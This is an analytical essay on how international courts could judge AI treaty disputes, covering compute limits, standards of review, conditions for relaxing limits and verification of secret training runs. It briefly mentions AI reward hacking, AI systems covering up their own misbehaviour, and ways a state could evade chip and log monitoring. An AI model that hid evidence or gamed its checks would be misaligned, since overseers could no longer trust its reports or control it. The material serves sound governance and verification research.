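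This would probably work against a small country. If the organisation withdrew Kenya's certificate, Germany would have little reason to risk its own by trading with Kenya as before. Enforcement would be harder against the United States, because Germany would then have to ban goods made with American AI, which might include a large share of its imports and much of what its own companies depend on. Every other member would have to do the same, so they would all have the same reason to refuse. If they refused together, the organisation would have to withdraw most of its certificates or give in.

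The organisation would also assess a country's whole system of oversight rather than each developer, so a country with one reckless developer might still pass. If it failed, its careful developers would lose their markets too. Certification resembles licensing more than adjudication, because the organisation checks a country against a standard and doesn't have to hear an opposing party. A country that lost its certificate would still want an independent review. It might try the WTO, since the import bans restrict trade. Trager and colleagues discuss in an appendix whether the bans would comply with trade law.

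The designs compare as follows.

| Plan | Who judges | How a case starts | Main rule | What the judges can do | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Council of the United States and China, by consensus | Any member complains | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Require monitoring, restrictions or surrender of hardware; call for sanctions | Member states |
| If Anyone Builds It | Council of 15 states, by majority | Any member complains | The same limit | The same measures | Member states |
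| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | A model crosses a compute threshold | No unacceptable risk | Require a pause | Member states |
| Trager and colleagues | International AI Organization | A country's regulation comes up for certification | Minimum standards of national oversight | Grant or refuse a certificate | Member states, through trade bans |

The final column is the same for all four plans. None lets the judges switch off machines themselves, though MIRI's draft lists remote shutdown as an option. In each plan, the body that decides whether someone has complied can also help write or change the standard, as regulators do, so none of the four has a separate court.

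Even if everyone agreed to use training compute to decide which models need oversight, the proposed thresholds would differ greatly. Scholefield and colleagues found that international oversight would begin at 10²¹ operations in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and at 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as many, in the plan of the campaign group PauseAI. No procedure for settling disputes could resolve this difference, because governments must choose a threshold before judges can apply it.

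### Leaving the judges until later

In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, published a plan for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general goals and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The best-known example is the UN climate convention. Governments might agree to this kind of treaty sooner because it postpones the hardest questions.

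According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Canadian plan lists nine possible protocols for sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it. The plan defines its risk thresholds qualitatively. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a system above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

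These words would leave judges far more to decide than MIRI's numbers would. Two experts who know how many chips ran and for how long should calculate roughly the same total of operations, but they may never agree on whether a risk is tolerable. A convention of this kind therefore has a greater need for an adjudicator, but governments would still have to negotiate a protocol to settle its members, its powers and who could bring a case. Governments could also join the convention and stay out of the protocol, as the United States joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

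José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommend naming the protocols at the start and setting a timetable for negotiating them. They also recommend establishing the verification and implementation mechanisms in the convention itself. It makes sense to include dispute settlement there too, because governments will find it easier to accept a court before they know which of them it will rule against.

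### A court whose rulings machines predict

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) is about what an AI system does once it can act by itself, whereas the plans described so far are for judging governments, countries or models in development. It proposes that all advanced civilian systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference by others. Examples are the right to life and the protection of property, while a right to education is positive because somebody has to provide it. Bajgar and Horenovsky chose negative rights partly because governments already widely accept them.

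An international convention would list the human rights that AI systems must respect, and an adjudication system would apply it. An AI system's behaviour would count as respecting human rights if, and only if, the adjudication system would judge that it does. The judges would hear only a small minority of cases. In the rest, the AI would predict how they would rule on each plan it was considering, and discard any plan it predicted they would condemn. Engineers could train it to predict rulings by using past ones as the correct answers, much as they train spam filters.

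This gives the court influence over millions of decisions without giving it control of any machine, but it makes accurate predictions very important. A system that considered a million plans a day and predicted the court correctly 99.9% of the time would still misjudge 1,000 of them daily. The errors would probably occur mostly in new situations, where there were few rulings to learn from and guidance mattered most. A capable system might also find plans that the court would approve only because the judges did not understand them.

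Bajgar and Horenovsky call their account of the governance system early and exploratory, and their main contribution is the definition of compliance. A rights court could be suited to judging a claim that a model had disabled a hospital, since patients' lives would be at stake. It would be much less useful for a hidden training run, because a developer that exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ operations has not yet killed anyone or damaged anything. A court that protects people from interference might therefore have no violation to condemn until it was too late.

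### A network instead of an overseer

All these designs give some central institution an important role, if only to maintain the standards. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, thinks a central institution is the wrong place to begin. He was responding to the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, which by his count more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. He considers its demands for testing and incident reports essential, but has doubts about its proposal to explore a new international institution.

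Komaitis worries mainly that too few people outside AI companies can test frontier models. Governments therefore depend on the companies for the evidence needed to regulate them, as would a new global body. He proposes building expertise at institutes in many countries and connecting them. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would share methods and incident reports, and use common standards so that test results from London and Nairobi could be compared.

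His model is the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries hand out numerical addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the network in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate responses. Teams appeared in many countries and industries, and from 1990 a forum let them exchange information, but the US centre did not become a world authority. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours several centres of effort, which can work on different problems at the same time.

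Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this weakens the comparison. He argues for a network on the grounds that AI is too complex and too widely spread for one centre to govern. That describes the use of AI in schools, courts and hospitals quite well, but it is a poor description of frontier training, which a few companies carry out in a limited number of very large data centres.

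The incentives differ as well. A company that ignores the internet's technical standards can't connect to everyone else, so it has a selfish reason to follow them. Security teams share warnings because a weakness in one network threatens the others. But a developer that secretly exceeds a training limit may end up with a better model than its rivals, so it needs a stronger reason to comply than compatibility.

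The best reply to Komaitis, though, is that a network of testers and a court do different jobs. If testers in London and Nairobi use the same methods and still disagree about a model, their governments will know precisely what the disagreement is about, but not which side is right or whether the developer has to stop. Some person or panel must decide that, and they don't have to oversee the whole of AI to do it. The network would give the judges evidence that the companies did not produce themselves, which Komaitis rightly says is missing.

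Something like this combination already exists for internet domain names. Since 1999, anyone who claims that somebody registered a domain name in bad faith, for instance to exploit a trademark, has been able to take the dispute to one of several organisations approved by ICANN. A panel of one or three people applies a common set of rules. If the complaint succeeds, the panel can order the transfer of the name, and the registrar that sold it makes the change unless the loser goes to a national court within ten working days. Registrars comply because their contracts with ICANN require it, and they could not sell most domain names without those contracts. No frontier developer yet depends on an international body in that way.

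## Can judges decide whether an AI system is safe enough?

Some problems are unsuitable for courts, however wise or well informed the judges are. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, makes the best-known argument for this view.

Fuller started from how people take part in a decision. Citizens take part in an election by voting, traders in a deal by bargaining, and the parties to a lawsuit by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments to someone who has to listen. A judge at a livestock show may be perfectly impartial but isn't adjudicating in Fuller's sense, because the owners have no right to argue their case. If the parties can take part only by arguing, the decision must be rational, since otherwise the hearing serves no purpose. The parties also need a principle to argue from. Someone who says "give me that" may be begging or threatening,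 but adding "I have a right to it" appeals to a standard that others can test.

Adjudication does not work for problems that Fuller called polycentric, in which each part of the answer changes the other parts. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the museums cannot usefully argue about one painting at a time. Another was a country whose courts set all wages and prices. A rise in the price of aluminium would affect dozens of steels and plastics, and a rise of four cents might affect different people from a rise of three. The judges could not invite everyone affected to the hearing, because they would not know who was affected until they had chosen a price. Fuller thought the only suitable ways to solve such problems were to let a manager decide or to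 let the parties bargain.

Fuller admitted that most lawsuits are polycentric to some degree. If a court holds that a railway was negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing, the same reasoning may apply to every crossing on the line, and accidents during construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save. Specialists in public law have since argued that courts and tribunals handle polycentric disputes more often than Fuller recognised. His test is therefore more useful as a warning about where judges are likely to go wrong than as a strict limit on which cases they may hear.

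Of the five kinds of AI dispute, an alleged breach of a training limit and a false declaration suit a court well, because both sides can argue from the text of the treaty. A complaint about an excessive countermeasure also suits a court, because the judges compare one response with one breach. A claim for cross-border harm is more like the railway case. If judges held after a single escape that a government should have made a company test its AI agents on computers with no internet connection, every other government would have to consider imposing the same duty on all its developers, even where isolation made the tests less realistic.

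Fuller's argument applies most strongly to disputes over whether a system is safe enough. Two institutes that disagree about whether a model can break into a defended network can show a court their tests. But deciding what is safe enough means choosing an acceptable risk, and most of the people affected by that choice would not be in the courtroom. Suppose the judges hold back a model until its developer shows that the chance of a serious cyberattack is below one in 10,000 a year. Hospitals that would have used the model have to wait, and customers move to a rival whose model may be less safe. If the judges had chosen one in 1,000, they might have approved the model, and the harm would have fallen on different people.

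### Precise rules and open standards

Governments can make much of this choice in advance so that judges don't have to. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive safely. The speed limit is a precise rule, which is easy to follow and enforce even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. "Drive safely" is an open standard, which leaves the decision until somebody judges a particular driver. In an AI treaty, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would be a precise rule, and a ban on "unacceptable risk" would be an open standard. Choosing the number is still polycentric, but governments do it by bargaining before any dispute arises.

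Even a precise rule leaves facts to argue about. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and state A has good evidence that a company in state B trained one model on 2,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the 989 trillion that Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶, or about 5.2 × 10²⁴, operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of their maximum speed that they achieve is called their utilisation.

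| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days | Result under a limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as A claims | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Breach, at about twice the limit |
| 19.3% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Exactly at the limit |
| 15%, as B claims | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Lawful |

The case depends on one disputed number, utilisation, and the judges only have to decide whether it was above about 19%. Fuller would not have objected to a court deciding this question.

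B might still lose under the treaty's definitions. Chips of this kind can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the total is the number of operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If B's company trained with 8-bit numbers at 15% of the chips' 8-bit speed, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company would have broken the limit.

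### When a clear rule misses the danger

A company could also keep to the limit and still build a dangerous model. The Institute for Law and AI calls this governance misspecification. Lawmakers often regulate a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about, and the proxy may stop reflecting it. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to finish the course quickly. It learned to drive in tight circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly while crashing into other boats.

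States have exploited poor proxies too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never technically in orbit. It agreed to a ban covering these missiles only in 1979. An international court hearing an American complaint in 1968 would have had to rule for the Soviet Union or interpret the treaty more broadly than its wording allowed.

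American controls on supercomputer exports had the opposite fault: they covered too much. In 1991 they applied to any computer that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. As ordinary computers caught up, the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this kind of control until 2006.

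A limit on training compute could cover more harmless projects as computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. Together, these changes cut the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that needed 8 × 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began, eight times the limit, would need only 10²⁴ three years later.

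The institute recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and letting an agency update it quickly. A purpose clause would help judges settle questions the text leaves open, such as whether to count three linked training runs as one. But they should not use it to lower the rule's numerical limit. A company cannot obey a limit that first appears in the judgment against it, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeal court partly because it thought the judges had invented obligations.

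An American court faced this temptation over a 1992 law on digital music recording. Record companies wanted the law to cover an early MP3 player, but the law's definitions left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law but followed the text.

That leaves governments or a technical body to change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that one draft treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom they cite, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. Regulators can move at roughly this speed. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips there that complied with the rules, and a year later the US Commerce Department banned those as well. A court that took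 a year to decide a case might be applying a threshold that had since changed, but this would do no harm if everyone knew which threshold applied on the day of the training run.

### Reviewing a safety case

An open standard such as "acceptably safe" covers dangers that nobody foresaw when governments wrote the treaty. But it also gives the judges much more to decide, so the treaty has to set the standard of review, which is how far they defer to someone else's technical or political judgement. They could repeat the whole safety assessment, but a court has neither the staff nor the knowledge for that. They could accept any decision that a regulator made in good faith, but state B would then be the only judge of its own companies. A more promising approach is to examine the reasoning behind the regulator's decision.

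In the earlier safety case, a developer claimed that its model could not break into a well-defended network without human help. Judges can review that claim without estimating the chance of a break-in. They can ask whether the developer gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, whether it tested the version it planned to release, and how it answered the foreign institute that saw the model succeed. If the developer ignored that result, the judges can send the safety case back to the national regulator. If it explained the result well, they can let the approval stand, even if they would have been more cautious themselves.

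A ruling would depend largely on whether developers had to prove that a model was safe or their accusers had to prove that it was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If the science leaves the question open, the side with the burden of proof loses, so a treaty that put that burden on developers would stop many more models than one that put it on accusers, even if the judges examined the evidence in the same way.

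### Whales

The fullest example of this kind of review is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). In 1982 the members of the whaling convention agreed to stop commercial whaling, but Article VIII still lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In 2005 Japan started a programme called JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia sued in May 2010, arguing that the programme was not for research.

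Japan at first argued that the court could ask only whether Japan's decision was arbitrary, plainly unreasonable or in bad faith. The court chose a stricter test, asking whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. To answer the second question, the judges looked at how many whales Japan planned to kill, how it had chosen that number, whether the actual catch matched the plan, and what science had resulted. They expected Japan to explain the basis of its decision. But they declined to judge whether the aims were important, whether the programme was the best way to achieve them, or who was right about whaling policy.

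Both sides called scientific experts. Australia, relying mainly on one of its experts, proposed four features that any scientific research must have, including a clear question and peer review. The judges thought the list described well-designed research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words, and they saw no need to write their own definition. They used the experts for narrower points. Experts on both sides agreed that killing whales can have a place in research, so the judges did not condemn the method itself. Australia's experts also described 20 years of progress in studying whales without killing them. The judges found no evidence that Japan had considered whether these techniques could replace some of the killing, even though it planned to catch about twice as many minke whales as in the last years of its previous programme.

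On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice held that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, was broadly scientific research, but that the evidence did not show that its design and operation were reasonable for its aims. According to the court's press release, Japan had therefore broken three provisions of the whaling convention's rules on catches. The court ordered Japan to end the programme. Japan complied, but began a smaller programme in 2015 and left the whaling commission in 2019.

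An AI treaty could easily produce a similar dispute. Suppose it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations except for safety research, and B permits a run of 5 × 10²⁴ to study how models deceive their users. The company then sells access to the model. In the whaling case, the court held that selling the meat did not by itself prove that the whales were killed for something other than research. Judges who followed that case would ask why the study needed such a large model, and whether anyone had considered a smaller one. If B had no answer, it would lose, and the judges would not have to decide how deceptive the model was.

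However, a company could do well under this method by documenting every alternative it had considered, and still build something dangerous. The whaling case also took almost four years, and Japan kept killing whales in the meantime.

### Hormones in beef

Trade judges have heard a case against a government that was more cautious than the governments complaining about it. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the WTO. WTO rules let a government decide how much risk from food it will accept, but require it to base its restrictions on a risk assessment.

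In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's appeal judges held that a panel should neither redo a government's risk assessment nor simply accept it. They also held that a responsible government may follow a minority of scientists if those scientists are qualified and respected. Europe still lost because its studies examined the hormones in general, not the residues in meat from treated cattle. It kept its ban on such meat, and the United States and Canada raised tariffs on European goods.

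Europe then commissioned more research, revised its law and argued that the tariffs should end. The panel in this second case took a strict approach and relied heavily on risk assessments by international bodies. The National Ag Law Center, an American research centre, explains that the appeal judges rejected this as too rigid. In the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), they criticised the panel for deciding for itself which scientists were right, when it should have asked whether Europe's assessment rested on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. Near the end of the whaling hearings, Japan accepted almost the same wording as the test for its own programme.

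The appeal judges also objected to two of the scientists who had advised the panel. Both had worked with an international committee whose conclusions about the same hormones Europe was disputing. The United States and Canada replied that excluding such scientists would leave few internationally recognised ones for panels to consult, according to a WTO news item (2008). A court for AI would have even more trouble finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer or for an institute that has already tested it.

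The second case did not settle whether Europe's revised ban was lawful. In 2009, 13 years after the first American complaint, the United States and Europe agreed that Europe would import more hormone-free beef and the United States would reduce its tariffs.

How far trade judges should defer to governments is still disputed. Du (2010), in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC-Hormones II*, calls it a recurring and delicate issue, and *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef*, another article on the later rulings, argues that the judges have not given a strong reason for their approach. An AI treaty would need a strong reason for its own approach, because deference helps whichever government made the decision under review. If country A bans a model from country B as too dangerous, deferring to A favours caution, and B loses some trade. If B approves its own company's model,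 deferring to B favours taking the risk, and people in A may be among the victims. A treaty could reasonably require judges to examine approvals more strictly than bans.

### When may the limits be relaxed?

If governments agree to limit AI training, someone will eventually have to decide when it is safe to raise the limit. This is the hardest question to give to judges. Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations could affect jobs, medicine, weapons and every member's position against its rivals, and raising it to 10²⁶ would affect them differently. Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed agreements on subjects from battleships to the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave.

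Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing a limit. He considers whether a condition tracks the real danger, whether members can verify that someone has met it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. The table gives his grades for accuracy and verifiability, and adds the question a court might have to answer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Question for a court |
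|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term ends | Low | High | Has the date passed? |
| Extraordinary events let a member withdraw | Low | Low | Were the events serious enough? |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Did AI cause this incident? |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Does the project meet the treaty's description? |
| Preparedness has improved | High | Medium | Have researchers met the agreed tests? |

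A fixed term is the simplest condition for ending the limit, but it is unrelated to safety. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend the final months preparing a much larger training run. Incidents are somewhat more informative. One database recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. But the systems in use under the treaty would be weaker than those it held back, so a year with few incidents would be poor evidence that the stronger ones were safe. A government that wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

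Better preparedness, which includes progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy. Members could leave the decision to a council of experts, but governments that weigh the risks differently might not accept its overall verdict. Members could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system's output is harmless, or can explain all of that output from the system's inner workings.

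A treaty could also require a system to withstand a fixed amount of attack. Finke describes a trial in which testers with a strong incentive spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all 10 test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all 10 within five days. A court could have correctly confirmed that the system passed the first trial, but raising the limit for that reason would still have been a mistake.

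Letting members withdraw after extraordinary events preserves their sovereignty but invites disputes about whether the events qualify. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not prevent such disputes, because general treaty law lets a state withdraw in rare cases after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke gives one likely example, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

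His own recommendation combines several of these conditions. The limit would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. The members would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build.

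This leaves the polycentric choice to bargaining, as Fuller would have advised, but gives the negotiators expert help. If the members agreed in the treaty that three independent teams must attack a system for 10,000 hours without success, a court could decide whether the teams were independent and had worked for 10,000 hours. It could not tell the members what to agree on. If the limit lapsed because they failed to agree, the government most eager to build could get its way by rejecting every condition. The government that most wanted to keep the limit would have the same power if the limit stayed until everyone agreed.

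## How would judges learn what happened inside a data centre?

A precise limit helps judges only if they can find out what the chips did, and the accused state controls the building, the records and most of the witnesses. Suppose a treaty makes states declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations. State B has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips, where a company says it only runs finished models for its customers. State A suspects that the company also secretly trained a new model there during a particular 90-day period. At the rate given earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy all the chips for about 29 days, or 290,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day).

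The company could have lied about its work at the declared site, or used chips that B never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will look for that part. If inspectors would notice 95% of lies about declared chips but only 20% of hidden sites, a careful cheat would use a hidden site and have about an 80% chance of going undetected.

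### What each kind of evidence can show

A would probably start by counting B's chips. Sales and shipping records show how many chips B bought and where they should be, but not what they were used for, and the records omit smuggled chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, while a developer could split a secret run between many small buildings. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay limits how far away it can be. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers could fake them.

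Inspectors at the site could count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would learn little about what the chips were doing, because a chip that is training a model looks the same as one that is answering customers. If B says that half the chips were idle but power meters show the site running near full power, the readings would cast doubt on B's claim. But serving customers also takes a lot of power, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could reliably distinguish it from training when a government is trying to hide the difference.

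Network traffic is more revealing. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data to combine their results, and a device on the cables could record it. Both governments would have to examine the device first, because the company's secrets would pass through it. Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder method, in which fast cables connect a group of, say, 128 chips to one another, but only a slow link connects the group to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from customers, but not the data that many groups would need to exchange to train a large model. Judges would then mainly need to know whether anyone had changed the cables.

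B's best defence would be to account for its chips' time. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. Suppose B's logs list customer jobs that used 600,000 of these. Inspectors could pick pieces of those jobs at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the results match, B has explained all but 300,000 chip-days, which is just enough for the suspected run. If B can explain another 50,000, the remaining 250,000 would be too few for a run of that size at the assumed speed.

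This method can clear B, but it can't prove a breach, because the unexplained chips may simply have been idle. The same job can also give slightly different results each time, and B might design false jobs to pass the test. The hardest practical problem is that both governments would need a data centre they trusted with their companies' code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The chips could instead keep signed records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the fullest view of any method, but both sides would have to trust the chips' maker, and B may not trust a chip designed in A. Less secure chips might also need replacing. The developer's ordinary logs are easier to alter, and the developer has a reason to do so. Its AI systems might alter them too. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in its *Updates* in October 2026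 that AI systems may cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

Judges could learn about a secret training run from the engineers who worked on it. A whistleblower could reveal a false log or a hidden building, and interviewers could look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts. This works less well when few people know and they are loyal, so a government could limit the work to a small, trusted group. Testimony may also be unreliable, because a witness might have a grudge or a poor memory.

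A's intelligence agencies can gather evidence without B's permission, for instance by intercepting messages or recruiting an informant. This evidence is the hardest for judges to test, because A will not want to explain how its agencies got it.

Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people are closest to ready, and Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Devices attached to chips and security features inside them are further off. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around both until researchers have made substantial progress and outsiders have tried hard to break them. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research. However, they say engineers could probably develop and test a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and monitors it in less than two years,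 and then fit it to existing chips. A tribunal that opened in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, witnesses and spies.

### Who has to prove what?

In international courts, the side that alleges a fact normally has the burden of proving it, so A would have to show that the run took place. The standard of proof is how sure the judges must be. The International Court of Justice has no single standard, but it requires stronger evidence for graver accusations. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, it required "fully conclusive" evidence.

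An AI treaty could set different standards of proof for different steps. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to send inspectors, since an unnecessary visit does limited harm. A finding of breach might require the judges to be nearly certain. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that might satisfy one government checking on another.

The International Court of Justice's first case, Corfu Channel, dealt with evidence that one side controlled. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control made direct proof hard to get, Britain could rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as the conclusion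 left "no room for reasonable doubt".

Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts must have noticed anyone laying mines there in normal weather. The court inferred from this that Albania had known about the mines, and decided that it should have warned the ships.

A could argue in the same way that B's officials must have known about a run that occupied every chip for a month, because they inspect the data centre and supply its power. This would help A prove what B's government knew, but A would first have to prove that the run happened. A secret training run may leave nothing for an outsider to see, whereas nobody doubted that mines had exploded under the British ships.

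### How weak clues add up

Judges rarely put numbers on their beliefs, but a numerical example can show how several weak clues make a strong case. Suppose that 5% of data centres like B's hide a large training run. A presents evidence of a signal at B's site, such as unusual network traffic, that appears at half of the sites with a hidden run and 5% of those without one. Among 2,000 such sites, 100 hide a run and 1,900 do not, so the signal would appear at 50 of the first group and 95 of the second. The chance that B is hiding a run is then 50 in 145, or about 34%, up from 5%.

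The general method is to multiply the odds by ten for each new signal of this strength.

| Evidence | Odds of breach to no breach | Probability of breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One signal | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Two independent signals | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| Three independent signals | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |

With two signals, A would win if the judges only had to think a breach more likely than not, but lose if they had to be 90% sure. The result also depends on how likely the judges thought a breach was before they saw the signals. A judge who first put the chance at 1% would raise it to only about 50% after the same two signals.

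The multiplication works only if the signals are independent. Suppose A's intelligence service and a newspaper both report a secret run, but both heard about it from the same engineer. The newspaper report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 34%. Signals from different sources can also share a cause. High power use and a warm roof in a satellite image both show that the chips were busy, and both would appear if the company had just gained a large customer. Judges would therefore need to ask where each piece of evidence came from, which is the information an intelligence service is least willing to give them.

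### When a state refuses to answer

A judge draws an adverse inference by treating a party's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt that party's case. International courts have been cautious about doing this. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over its ships' orders because they were secret, and the court drew no conclusion against it. The WTO's appeal judges were bolder in 1999, when Canada withheld details of its financing for regional jets. They held that a panel may draw such an inference, although they let stand the panel's decision not to draw one in that case.

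A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of a breach if innocent states would often refuse too. Suppose A has one good signal, so the probability of a breach is 34%, and B then refuses. If guilty states are twice as likely to refuse as innocent ones, the probability rises only to about 51%. An innocent B might refuse to protect its company's trade secrets or a military project in the same building. Better ways to protect secrets would remove this reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

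The treaty could also make refusal itself a breach, or require judges to presume that a state blocking inspectors is hiding something. Baker and colleagues report that nuclear non-proliferation works similarly. The presumption would need limits, since A could otherwise make accusations just to get its experts into B's best data centre.

### Secret evidence

Both sides would have secrets to protect. B's company would not want A to see its code, and A would not want B to identify its informant. A sealed hearing, which the International Court of Justice can order, keeps out the public and the press but not the other side. The WTO panel in the Airbus dispute went further. It let only approved people read the most sensitive commercial figures, at secure sites, and removed confidential figures from its published ruling. These measures work for prices, but one approved person who remembered how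 a new training method worked could reveal most of what makes it valuable.

Some national courts, including those in Britain and Canada, let a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence and argue for someone who cannot see it. The lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation the person could have given. A government accused of a serious breach would probably object to such a trial, even if its own courts used the same procedure.

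Neutral experts could visit B's data centre and tell the judges their conclusions without giving A the code. They could also question A's informant in private. But neither side could properly challenge reasons it had not seen, and Fuller thought the chance to argue made a hearing worth holding. The experts' own computers would also attract thieves. METR says it sorts its information into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

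A computer could also limit what anyone learns to a yes or a no. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, in which each side supplies encrypted data that only a program approved by both can read. B would put in its logs and code, A would put in its tests, and the program would reveal only whether B had passed. Baker and colleagues explain that so short an answer gives A little chance to extract secrets, and that keeping the tests hidden makes it harder for B to prepare for them. But the program must give only a few answers, because 20 yes-or-no answers could distinguish between about a million possibilities. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions. And a judge who received only a "no" could not tell whether B had cheated or the program was faulty.

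### Who would the experts be?

The naval experts in the Corfu Channel case came from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which had no part in the dispute. A court for AI would struggle to find experts as independent, because even those who don't work for a developer usually need its permission to study its models.

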